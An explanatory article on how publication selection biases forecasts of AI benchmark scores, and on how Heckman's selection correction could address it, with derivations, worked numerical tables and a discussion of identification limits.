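# The Heckman selection correction and forecasts of AI benchmark progress drawn from published papers

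## How are AI benchmark scores forecast from published papers?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. MMLU, for example, is a collection of four-option exam questions across dozens of subjects, and a system's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Forecasters collect such scores from research papers, plot them by date, fit a line or curve, and extend it to later years. But papers report only part of what researchers try, and poor scores are probably less likely to be published than good ones. Economists have faced the same problem in other data since the 1970s. Their best-known remedy is James Heckman's selection correction, which jointly models whether a result is observed and how large it is.

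### Scores and records

Here, an attempt is one system or method scored on a benchmark, whether or not anyone publishes the score. A record, called the "state of the art" or SOTA in AI papers, is a score higher than every earlier published score on the same benchmark. On a plot of all published scores by date, the records form a staircase along the upper edge.

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,079 curves of record scores over time, from 654 vision and language benchmarks, into three clusters by shape. The record rose fairly steadily in 460 curves, rose early and then flattened in 378, and stayed flat for a long stretch and then jumped in 241. A straight line is therefore a natural description of fewer than half of the curves.

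A score also depends on how the tester runs the system. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a deliberately plain set-up and got about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The best public set-up known to use that model reached 62.2%, so a forecaster's data can include two scores for the same model that are about 29 points apart.

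### Fitting a line and extending it

The simplest forecast treats the score as a + b × t, where t is the date in years. Least squares finds the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the data points and the line, and b is the estimated yearly rise. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a typical example. It uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, in human working time. The paper keeps only the 10 GPT models out of 32, converts release dates to day counts, takes the logarithm of task length, fits a line by least squares and extends it to the end of 2030.

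A logarithmic scale suits task length, which has no upper limit, but a straight line fitted to rising percentage scores eventually passes 100%. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put MMLU accuracy at roughly 44% in 2020 and over 86% by 2024. A straight line through 44% and 86% rises 10.5 percentage points a year, passes 100% in the first half of 2025 and reaches an impossible 107% in 2026.

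The usual fix is the logit transformation. For a score p written as a fraction, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6, so the climb from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than the climb from 50% to 90%. The forecaster fits a straight line to the transformed scores, extends it, and converts the result back to a score with the inverse function, the sigmoid 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). On the percentage scale, the forecast follows an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100%. Scores of exactly 0 or 100% would become infinite, so analysts first move them slightly inward, as *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does in predicting missing benchmark scores. The two MMLU figures become −0.24 and 1.82, a rise of 0.51 a year, and the forecast for 2026 is 94.5%.

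Forecasters have a reason to expect an S-curve besides the formula's convenience. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assume that a system scores near zero on a benchmark that is far too hard for it and near 100% on one that is far too easy, with the score rising roughly in line with ability in between. They add that the actual limits are often different. Guessing alone earns about 25% on four-option questions, and errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect system below 100%.

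Those limits are hard to estimate from a handful of records. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted straight lines and two kinds of S-curve to the running maximum score on each of five benchmarks. The preferred curve for MMLU levelled off at 94%, and the one for HumanEval, a programming benchmark, at 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. Each S-curve had four adjustable parameters but was fitted to only seven to ten points. With a ceiling of 94%, the same two MMLU figures give a forecast of 91.6% for 2026, about three points lower than before. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found that S-curves fitted to a time series tend to predict its future poorly unless the data already run from before the curve's turning point to after it.

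Pimpale and colleagues fitted several forecasting methods to earlier models and tested them on later ones, counting only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. An S-curve fitted directly to release date had a root-mean-square error of about 12.5 percentage points. Their best method, which first predicted a general capability measure and then converted it into a benchmark score, had an error of 8.2 points. With errors this large, a distortion of a point or two a year would be hard to notice over a short horizon. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, found the frontier rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and projected that rise three years ahead, to October 2028. As Sarma and colleagues point out, any such projection assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

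### Papers with Code

A forecaster who wants to cover many benchmarks needs scores that someone has already collected. For several years, forecasters could get these from Papers with Code, a website that began in 2018 and joined Facebook AI, now part of Meta, in 2019. It linked papers to their code and kept a leaderboard for each combination of task, dataset and metric. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that authors and third parties could submit results, with help from software that extracted tables from papers.

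Ott and colleagues called the site the largest collection of AI benchmark results by a wide margin. But only 1,935 of the 3,765 vision and language benchmarks they drew from it had results at three or more dates, so about half could hardly support a trend. The site also missed record results. Ott and colleagues sampled 365 papers that cited one of 20 benchmark datasets, and 14 of them reported a new record. From those 14, they estimated that the site held about a third of the papers with record results. With so few papers, sampling error alone means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to about a half.

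Leaderboards of this kind also tend to keep only the best results from each paper. An earlier leaderboard dataset had taken 295 results from 43 papers. For *MetaLead*, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) went back to those papers and recorded every experimental result they could find, 3,568 in total. That total overstates how much was missing, because 1,919 of the results were baselines, older or simpler methods that a paper includes for comparison. The other 1,649 came from the papers' own methods and their variations, more than five times as many results as the earlier dataset had. A forecaster working from leaderboards therefore uses data that has been selected twice, first by the decision to publish and then by the choice of which published results to list.

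Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), a page by a would-be successor, dates the closure to 24 and 25 July and puts the site's final size at 9,327 leaderboards. López-Moreno and colleagues count the historical benchmark tables among the losses and consider the lost information not fully recoverable. The damage to forecasting looks smaller, since Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and datasets, hosts the *paperswithcode Archive*, which includes a copy of the evaluation tables. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), which tries a selection model on benchmark scores, uses a frozen copy of the site's evaluation data. A frozen copy gets no new entries, so a trend fitted to it includes no results from the past year's models.

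Replacements for PapersWithCode are growing. Niels Rogge (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, announced a revival at paperswithcode.co in May 2026 with about 3,000 results. By November, Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, described that site as the best-known leaderboard in machine learning. Ritzert's own collection covers only one subfield, methods for data in the form of networks, yet it holds 27,723 results from 885 papers because it uses a language model to extract results from tables. Better extraction recovers more of the scores that papers report, but it can't recover scores that were never reported.

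### Which trend does the forecaster want?

Costa (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that a forecast for a given date needs to state exactly what quantity it predicts before anyone fits a curve. For benchmark scores, there are at least three candidates for that quantity.

The typical-attempt trend is the change over time in the average score of all attempts, published or not. Research managers would want it to judge what an ordinary team can expect from a year of the field's progress, and economists would want it to study how productive AI research is.

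The published-record trend is the change in the best published score. It is useful to people whose questions are about public results, such as a participant in a forecasting contest that will be decided by a leaderboard, or a company that can only buy what its suppliers have announced. Pimpale and colleagues forecast the performance of the best model known at a given time because, they argue, frontier performance determines what people can automate and frontier models are the most likely to bring new risks.

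The full-frontier trend follows the best score achieved anywhere, including scores that companies have kept private. Safety planners have the most reason to use this trend. Sarma and colleagues observe that a capability will probably exist first inside the company that developed it, and that a dangerous capability can have consequences before it is widely deployed.

Whether a set of published scores is biased depends on what the forecaster wants to estimate. Suppose a collection contained every published record and nothing else. It would need no correction for estimating the trend in published records, but it would almost certainly overestimate the score of a typical attempt. It could match or underestimate the full frontier, meaning the best scores achieved whether published or not, but it could not overestimate it, because adding unpublished scores can never lower the best one. If companies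 always held a record back for six months and records rose by 10 points a year, the published line would have the correct slope but sit 5 points below the full frontier. If the delay grew longer over the years, the published line would also be too flat.

### When the gap is steady and when it grows

Selection bias is the error that arises when the chance of observing a result depends on the result itself. Its effect on a forecast depends on whether the bias changes over time. In a hypothetical example, the average attempt on a benchmark scores 40% in year 0 and gains 5 points a year. Forecasters see only the published scores, which are higher than the average for all attempts, and fit a straight line to six years of them.

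| Scores behind the line | Year 0 | Year 6 | Yearly rise | Forecast for year 9 | Line reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 40 | 70 | 5 | 85 | year 10 |
| Published, always 6 points above average | 46 | 76 | 5 | 91 | year 8.8 |
| Published, gap growing from 2 to 8 points | 42 | 78 | 6 | 96 | year 8 |

If the gap stays at 6 points, the line is too high everywhere but has the right slope. This is level bias, which doesn't affect an estimate of the speed of progress but makes a forecast of when the average attempt will reach 90% more than a year too early. If the gap grows from 2 to 8 points over six years, the line is one point a year too steep. This is slope bias, and its error grows as the line is extrapolated, from 8 points at the end of the data to 11 points three years later.

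Whether the bias affects the level or the slope depends on the scale. A gap of 6 points equals 0.24 on the logit scale when the average attempt scores 50%, and 0.98 when it scores 90%. A publication rule that causes pure level bias in percentages will therefore cause slope bias in logits as scores approach 100%. Costa found the same sensitivity when comparing six models' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The fitted slope between the two benchmarks was 0.98 in logits, close to a constant shift, and 1.31 in percentages.

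Real data don't include the row for all attempts, so the size of the gap and its growth are unknown. Can a selection model such as Heckman's recover the trend a forecaster wants from published scores? If the rule that decides which scores are published is unknown, how much could it change the forecast?

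## Which results go unpublished, and who decides?

Whether a result is published depends on at least four separate decisions. Researchers decide whether to write it up, reviewers decide whether to accept the paper, authors choose which scores to put in it, and companies decide whether to disclose a model at all. The simplest rule a forecaster could assume is that researchers publish a result only if it beats every earlier one. The forecaster would then know exactly which scores were missing, but this rule doesn't account for the separate decisions.

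### Writing up a result

*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) attributes publication bias to both authors' reluctance to report negative results and journals' preference for positive ones, and says it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, Boulesteix and Eugster (2012) imagine ten teams trying the same idea, which does not work. Eight teams get disappointing results and publish nothing. One sees an improvement by chance, another tunes the method until it looks better, and both publish. Readers then find two successes and no failures. The scenario is deliberately exaggerated, but Boulesteix and Eugster say most researchers, themselves included, probably have more ideas that disappoint than succeed.

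In a later, longer paper with the same title, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) tested how one-sided the literature was. They went through 5,100 articles published from 2010 to 2012 in seven journals of machine learning, computational statistics and bioinformatics, and found 55 that compared classification methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none presented it as a failure. But only about a third of the 43 claimed that the new method was generally more accurate than its rivals. About another third claimed similar accuracy plus some other advantage, such as speed, and the rest claimed only that the method did about as well as existing ones.

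If these journals had published only record results, they would have excluded most of those papers. Their rule seems to have been closer to "not clearly worse" than to "better than everything before", though the sample is small and old, and sorting the claims took a good deal of judgement.

Published results look much more one-sided in one specialty, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for papers that compare the speed of this approach with that of standard numerical methods. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method and only 4 reported doing worse. But 60 of the 76 used a weak baseline, such as an inefficient method or one running at needlessly high accuracy. When McGreivy and Hakim redid ten of the comparisons with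 a stronger baseline, the standard method won seven, which means that many of the claimed wins are not records.

These surveys count what papers claim, so they miss projects that researchers dropped. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) summarises better evidence from social science. One group of researchers followed experiments run through a shared survey programme. Null results, those with no statistically detectable effect, were less likely to be published, largely because researchers were less likely to write them up and submit them. Another group had confidential data on journal submissions and found that peer review did little to change the distribution of results. If machine learning works the same way, most of the missing scores never reached a reviewer. Reviewers could still be partly responsible, since researchers may drop a project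 because they expect a rejection.

### Getting past the reviewers

Reviewers sometimes judge a machine-learning paper by whether it beats the best published result. *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* (Rogers and Augenstein, 2020) lists "results not surpassing SOTA" among the shortcuts that reviewers in language research use to judge papers quickly. The field's main reviewing platform has since told reviewers to avoid such shortcuts, but they persist. *LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a report from the 2023 ACL conference, a leading venue in the field, in which shortcuts of all kinds made up 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews.

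Criticizing a paper for failing to beat the record is only one of these shortcuts, and probably not the most common. Purkayastha and colleagues had experts label 500 passages from reviews. The most common shortcut was demanding extra experiments without a good reason, followed by complaints about novelty and language errors. None of this measures how much a paper's chance of acceptance falls when it misses the record. Some venues seek out negative results. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) cites a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, that showcases unexpected negative results.

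### Choosing which scores to report

A published paper can still leave out its unfavorable results. McGreivy and Hakim compared their 76 papers that claimed a speed advantage with a random sample of 60 papers on a machine-learning approach known to be slower than standard methods. Both groups solved similar equations, so they should have mentioned speed about equally often if reporting were unbiased. But 80% of the first group gave a speed comparison in the abstract, against 8% of the second, and only 12% of the second group gave one anywhere in the paper. The gap is partly due to selection, because a paper could enter the first group only if it reported a speed comparison somewhere. Even without the comparison between groups, 12% is strikingly low, since speed is the main reason to want such a method.

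Authors can also choose the benchmarks on which their method looks good. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that, with a suitable choice of just four datasets, 46% of the forecasting models tested could appear to be the best and 77% could appear in the top three. These figures don't measure how often authors report selectively.

Companies leave such gaps too. When the research organisation Epoch AI collected developers' own scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it found that the French company Mistral had not reported one for Mistral Large, so it used another tester's score. We can't tell from one missing score why it is missing, and only a statistical test across many models could show a habit of leaving out benchmarks on which a model did poorly.

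### Choosing which version of a model to show

The strongest AI models now come from companies, which can publish or withhold a score without a reviewer's approval. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies did this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that scores models using votes from users who compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The leaderboard let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one.

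Singh and colleagues identified the unnamed models in a sample of comparisons from January to March 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. When they included the leaderboard for image tasks, Meta's total rose to 43. They could not see the private versions' final scores, so they could not measure how much either company gained.

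For "The Leaderboard Illusion", a team mostly from Cohere, which had its own models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference. A company free to publish only the higher score could therefore have passed four competitors without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

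The advantage grows with the number of versions. Suppose a company tests identical copies whose scores are normally distributed around the true value with standard deviation σ. On average, the best score will be too high by 0.56σ with 2 copies, 1.54σ with 10, and 2.0σ with 27. If the margins in the Cohere experiment are 95% intervals, σ is a little under 11 points, so the best score would be about 6 points too high with 2 copies and about 21 points too high with 27. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is genuine. The luck in companies' scores would cause only level bias if they always tested the same number of versions, but it would also cause slope bias if they tested more each year.

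Luck also affects the record scores that papers report. According to *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), most comparisons between top models lack the statistical support that the phrase "state of the art" implies. Many models with the highest average score don't win consistently, or lose first place after small changes to the comparison.

### Published scores far below the record

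Companies also release models that have no chance of setting a record. By November 2026, Meta had released Muse Ember, a low-cost model. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, gave it 36 on an index that combines several benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index. Meta's larger model, Muse Wonder, scored 44, but Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task, which was reason enough to release it. Once a model is publicly available, outsiders can test it and publish its scores whether or not the company wants them to.

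Academic papers add many more scores from models behind the frontier. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of publications from January 2022 to April 2026 and used a language model to pick out 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one available to the public at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale.

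Among the 12,668 papers with usable data, the best model tested was behind the public frontier in 82%. The median gap was 10.45 ECI points, about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. The exact size is uncertain because most papers don't include test dates. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that did include a date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

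In the audit, the gap also widened by 4.07 points a year. A trend fitted to these papers would therefore underestimate both how good the best public models are and how fast they improve. A rule of publishing only records would suggest the opposite error. Most of the audited papers were tests of existing models on practical tasks, not attempts to set records. A forecaster who collects scores from papers needs to separate such studies from papers that propose new methods.

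### Strong models that stay private

The records-only rule fails in the other direction too, because companies sometimes keep their strongest systems private. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof. The proof doesn't show that the model would have topped any particular leaderboard, but a collection of scores from released models would have had no entry for it.

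A company can also stop a release for reasons unrelated to benchmark scores. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It is unknown whether the model would have set any records, and a forecaster can't treat its absence as a sign of a high or low score.

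### How political scientists measured the filter

No one has measured the overall strength of publication selection in AI, but a study in political science shows one way to do it. Briggs and colleagues used a language model to read 101,475 articles published since 2010 in 156 journals and classify the findings in their abstracts. On a sample in which experts had settled every disagreement between coders, the model missed fewer details than trained graduate students did. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported at least one non-null result in the abstract, and 1.7% reported only null results.

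Measuring how strong the selection was requires an estimate of how many null results to expect. The estimate is based on the assumptions that 75% of the hypotheses political scientists test are true, that a test detects a true effect 25% of the time, and that it wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time when there is none. The expected share of null results is 1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80. If each study runs five independent tests, about 33% of studies (0.8⁵) will find only null results. Under these assumptions, a study with only null results has about a 4% chance of being published with any of them in its abstract. Across a range of plausible assumptions, significant results were between 10 and 100 times as likely as null results to appear in print.

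AI researchers could copy part of this method fairly easily. Gringras and Salahshoor have already used a language model to extract details from thousands of AI papers, and a similar project could record whether each published score beat the best earlier score on the same benchmark. The expected rate would be harder to find. Researchers can use statistical theory to predict how often a test will give a null result, but they have no formula for how often an AI attempt should beat the record. They would have to count the attempts, including the ones that teams abandoned. They would also need rejected papers to separate authors' choices from reviewers' choices, which Briggs and colleagues could not do. Even a very large survey of papers would miss models that companies never disclosed.

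### Which way does the selection run?

In political science, selection against null results seems to have been stable. Of statistical articles, 1.8% had abstracts reporting only null results in 2010–2014, and 1.7% did in 2020–2024. AI may well be different, because academic and company decisions can have opposite effects on which results are published, and the balance between them can change.

In Heckman's model, the sign of the error correlation, which is the correlation between the unexplained parts of publication and of the score, gives the direction of selection. It is positive if scores that are unusually high for their date are more likely to be published, as academic selection would suggest, and negative if they are less likely to be, as would happen if companies kept their best systems private. Even among companies the sign is uncertain, because they also discard weak versions, as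 the private testing on Chatbot Arena illustrates.

If academics and companies select results for publication differently, a change in their shares of all attempts can distort the trend in published scores. Suppose published academic scores average 4 points above all academic attempts, while published company scores average 6 points below all company attempts, and both groups publish the same share of their attempts. If companies make 10% of the attempts in year 0, published scores will average 3 points too high (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6). If the companies' share rises steadily to 60% by year 5, published scores will average 2 points too low that year (0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 6). The fitted trend will be one point a year too flat, even though neither group has changed how it selects results.

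Disclosure habits may also be changing. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI developers on how much they disclose. The index covers much more than benchmark results, so the fall is only indirect evidence that companies are withholding more scores. A model that assumed one error correlation for all years and developers could estimate a value near zero, and so apply almost no correction, if strong selection in one group offset strong selection in the opposite direction in another.

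## How does the Heckman correction work, and what information does it need?

James Heckman developed the correction in the 1970s while studying women's wages. Surveys recorded wages only for women who had jobs, but he wanted to know what employers would have offered all women. In his 1974 model, a woman takes a job only if the wage she is offered is higher than her reservation wage, the lowest wage she would accept. Women with low offers are therefore more likely to be missing from the wage data, and the average wage of working women tends to exceed the average offer to all women.

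The missing wages can also make effects appear that don't exist. Suppose having children raises a woman's reservation wage but doesn't change her offers. Mothers will then accept only the better offers, so working mothers will earn more on average than other working women. A regression on working women alone would make it look as if children raise wages.

In 1979 Heckman described selection bias as a missing-variable problem. A regression on the observed cases gives wrong answers because it leaves out the average effect of selection on each case. An analyst who can calculate that effect can add it to the regression as a variable and use least squares.

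### From wages to benchmark scores

For benchmark scores, attempts take the place of women, scores take the place of wages, and publishing takes the place of having a job. The outcome equation describes the score of every attempt, published or not:

score = a + b × t + u

Here t is the date in years and b is the yearly rise in the trend for typical attempts. The error u covers everything that puts an attempt above or below the trend, such as the team's skill, its computing budget and luck. The error averages zero and has standard deviation σ.

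The selection equation describes whether the score appears in print. It does so if z + v is greater than zero, where

z = c + d × t + e × w

Whether a score is published depends on a predictable part, the selection index z, and an unpredictable part, the error v. The index depends on the date and any other recorded characteristic w, such as whether the team works at a university or a company. The data show whether a score appeared but not how close the decision was, so the units of the index are arbitrary, and by convention v has a standard deviation of 1. If v follows a normal distribution, the chance of publication is Φ(z), the normal cumulative probability. An index of 0 means a 50% chance, and −1 means about 16%.

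The correlation ρ between the errors u and v links the two equations. If ρ is zero, published scores are a fair sample of all scores from the same date, even if 99% of attempts go unpublished.

### Deriving the correction

Heckman assumed that u and v are jointly normal, so u = ρσ × v + r, where r is a remainder independent of v. An attempt is published when v is greater than −z. This condition does not depend on r, so r still averages zero among published attempts. The average of u among them is therefore ρσ times the average of v when v is greater than −z.

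Calculus gives that last average. The integral of v × φ(v) from −z upwards, where φ is the normal density, equals φ(z). Dividing by Φ(z), the share of attempts above the cut-off, gives the inverse Mills ratio, λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z). The result is the central formula of the method:

E[score | published] = a + b × t + ρσλ(z)

The last term is the average amount by which published scores exceed the trend. Suppose σ is 4 percentage points and ρ is 0.5, so ρσ is 2 points.

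| Selection index z | Published share | λ | Published scores exceed the trend by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84.1% | 0.288 | 0.6 points |
| 0 | 50% | 0.798 | 1.6 points |
| −1.00 | 15.9% | 1.525 | 3.1 points |
| −1.28 | 10% | 1.755 | 3.5 points |
| −1.64 | 5% | 2.063 | 4.1 points |
| −2.33 | 1% | 2.665 | 5.3 points |

The excess grows slowly as publication becomes rarer. Cutting the published share from 50% to 1% only slightly more than triples it. If the share stays the same over the years, so does the excess, which biases the level of the published scores but not their slope. If the share falls from 50% to 10% over five years, the excess grows by 1.9 points, and a true rise of 5 points a year looks like about 5.4. A rising share makes the trend look too flat. If ρ is negative, all these errors change sign.

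### Two ways to fit the model

Heckman's two-step estimator needs only standard regression tools:

1. List all attempts, published and unpublished, and fit a probit model, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to other variables through the normal cumulative probability. Here the outcome is publication, and the fit gives estimates of c, d and e.
2. Use those estimates to calculate z, and then λ, for each published attempt. Regress the published scores on the date and λ by least squares. The coefficient on the date estimates b, the yearly rise for all attempts, and the coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.

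The usual standard errors from this regression are wrong because λ is estimated and because the scatter of published scores varies with z. Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, give the corrected formula and show how to separate ρ from σ. The estimate of σ² is the average squared residual plus the squared coefficient on λ times the average of λ(λ + z). Dividing the coefficient on λ by σ then gives the estimate of ρ. This estimate can fall outside the possible range for a correlation, −1 to 1. In one of their simulations, the true value was 1 and the estimate was 1.15.

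The alternative is maximum likelihood, which fits both equations together. A computer tries different values of the parameters and looks for the ones that make the observed data most probable. Each unpublished attempt contributes the probability that it would not appear, 1 − Φ(z). Each published attempt contributes the probability density of its score times the chance that an attempt with that score would appear:

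(1/σ) × φ(k) × Φ((z + ρk) / √(1 − ρ²)), where k = (score − a − b × t) / σ

Here k is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the trend. If ρ is 0.5 and z is −1, an attempt 8 points above the trend has a 50% chance of appearing, one on the trend has a 12% chance, and one 8 points below it has a 1% chance. The computer multiplies the contributions of all attempts and searches for the parameter values that make the product largest.

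Maximum likelihood uses the whole distribution of scores, so it is more precise than the two-step method when the assumptions hold. In 1976 it cost $700 in computer time, compared with $15 for the two-step method, and Heckman recommended the cheaper method for exploratory work. Cost no longer matters, but the numerical search for the maximum likelihood can still stop in the wrong place. When Toomet and Henningsen refitted a textbook example about women's wages from a poor starting point, the search failed. A more robust search then found a solution that fitted the data better than the textbook's, with a log-likelihood of −1,480 compared with −1,581.

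### Censored and truncated data

The probit model needs a row for every attempt, including those with no published score. Heckman had such rows because his surveys covered women with and without jobs and recorded characteristics such as age, schooling and children for both groups. Statisticians call such data censored because the outcome is missing for some cases but those cases are still recorded. In truncated data, those cases are not recorded at all.

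A collection of papers is a truncated sample because it contains no unpublished results. A probit model fitted to 500 published scores would put the chance of publication at 100%. At that value λ is zero, so the correction would change nothing, however strong the real selection was.

Some AI data are censored. Mistral reported no GPQA score for Mistral Large, for example, but the model is on record. A forecaster could list every released model, record which ones have a score from their developer, and fit a selection equation to the list. This would correct for missing scores among released models, but not for companies' private versions or abandoned academic projects.

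Heckman noted that truncated data could still be used if the analyst could get λ from another source, such as a different data set or even personal judgement. The accuracy of the corrected trend would then depend on that outside estimate. For benchmark scores, this means assuming what share of results was published each year, or finding a separate count of attempts.

Researchers can also fit the likelihood to published scores alone by dividing each published attempt's contribution by Φ(z). They must then infer the publication rule from the shape of the score distribution. If ρ is positive, selection removes more low scores than high ones, which skews the distribution. But a leaderboard that lists only the best result from each paper also skews it, and a ceiling near 100% compresses the high scores. These causes can't be distinguished using the published scores alone.

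### Identification by an instrument

Even with a full list of attempts, the data must contain enough information to separate selection from the trend. The most reliable source of this information is an instrument, a variable that affects whether a score appears but does not directly affect the score.

Suppose a conference holds a lottery after all the teams in a field have finished their work, and the winners get an easier route to publication. The winners publish 50% of their attempts and the losers 16%. The average attempt at that date scores 60%, and ρσ is again 2 points. The winners' published scores average 61.60% and the losers' 63.05%, because the losers' scores had to pass a stricter filter.

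A forecaster who knows the two published shares and the two averages can calculate the 60% without seeing any unpublished scores. The shares give λ values of 0.798 and 1.525, which differ by 0.727. The averages differ by 1.45 points, and dividing 1.45 by 0.727 gives a ρσ of 2. Subtracting 2 × 0.798 from the winners' average leaves 60%.

The method depends on the lottery having no other connection with scores. If the losers' work were one point better for some unrelated reason, the same arithmetic would give 58.9%, which is wrong by slightly more than one point.

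Toomet and Henningsen warn that good instruments are rare because the two requirements for one tend to conflict. The textbook example they refitted uses family income and the presence of children to explain which women work, and leaves both out of the wage equation. That is valid only if neither is related to the wages employers offer. For AI papers, a change in a conference's acceptance rules might work as an instrument, provided teams didn't change their methods in response.

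### Identification by normality alone

In principle, Heckman's model can work without an instrument. If the date is the only variable in both equations, the trend is a straight line in time and ρσλ is a curve. With enough data, least squares can use the curvature to separate the two. But the shape of the curve is known only because the model assumes normal errors.

Toomet and Henningsen simulated 500 cases with a true slope of 1 and an error correlation of −0.7, and fitted the model by maximum likelihood. With an instrument, the standard error of the slope was 0.16. Without one, it was 0.45, and the estimated error correlation was −0.13 with a standard error of 0.73. An analyst who saw only the results without an instrument would have had no reason to suspect selection, even though it was strong.

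They then widened the range of the selection variable, which now ran from −5 to 5 instead of from 0 to 1, still without an instrument. The standard error of the slope fell to 0.05, and the estimated correlation was −0.77, close to the true value. Almost every case at the top of the new range was observed and almost none at the bottom, so λ curved sharply. Part of the improvement would have happened even without this curvature, because any slope is easier to estimate when its variable covers a wider range.

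The errors in those simulations were normal. Toomet and Henningsen also tried strongly skewed errors in a related model with two outcome equations and no instrument. The fit usually failed to converge. One run that converged gave an intercept estimate of −0.55 with a standard error of only 0.06, when the true value was 0.

There is good reason to doubt that the errors in benchmark scores are normally distributed. Scores can't exceed 100%, so errors near that ceiling have less room above the trend than below it. The logit transformation removes the ceiling, but errors that are normal in logits are not normal in percentages. A forecaster who relies on normality must therefore decide which scale it holds on, and that choice is hard to make from published scores alone.

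Honoré and Hu (2020), in *Selection Without Exclusion*, show that with neither a normality assumption nor an instrument, even unlimited data give only a range of possible slopes. The range can still be useful. In one of their simulated designs, where the true coefficient was 1, it ran from 0.66 to 1.00. Heckman's two-step estimates from samples of 1,000 cases were far more spread out, with 5% below 0.33 and 5% above 1.71. However, this comparison is tilted in the range's favor because Honoré and Hu calculated the range from 100 million simulated cases, so it contains almost no sampling error.

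The height of the trend line is harder to recover than its slope. Without a known error distribution, a constant excess in published scores cannot be distinguished from a higher trend. The solution is to rely on cases that were almost certain to be observed, for which λ is near zero. A working paper by Corradi finds that estimators of this kind can gain precision much more slowly than ordinary regression as the data grow. For benchmarks, a forecaster would need a group of attempts whose scores are nearly always published, whatever the result.

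### Why a time trend is a hard case

λ is nearly linear in the selection index over the range of published shares that a forecaster is likely to see. Suppose the date is the only variable in both equations and the selection index rises from −1 to 1 over four years, raising the published share from 16% to 84%.

| Year | Selection index | Published share | λ | Closest straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
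| 0 | −1 | 16% | 1.525 | 1.474 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 31% | 1.141 | 1.163 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.798 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 69% | 0.509 | 0.541 |
| 4 | 1 | 84% | 0.288 | 0.231 |

The published share grows more than fivefold, but λ stays within 0.06 of a straight line. With ρσ at 2 points, this departure from a straight line changes the average published score by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The correction must detect that small change in scores that typically vary by about 4 points around the trend.

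Econometricians call this problem collinearity. When two explanatory variables are strongly correlated, a regression can measure their combined effect well but not their separate effects. In this example, the correlation r between λ and time is about −0.995. Adding λ to the regression multiplies the standard error of the slope by 1/√(1 − r²), which is about 9.7 using the unrounded r. Restoring the lost precision would take about 94 times as many papers.

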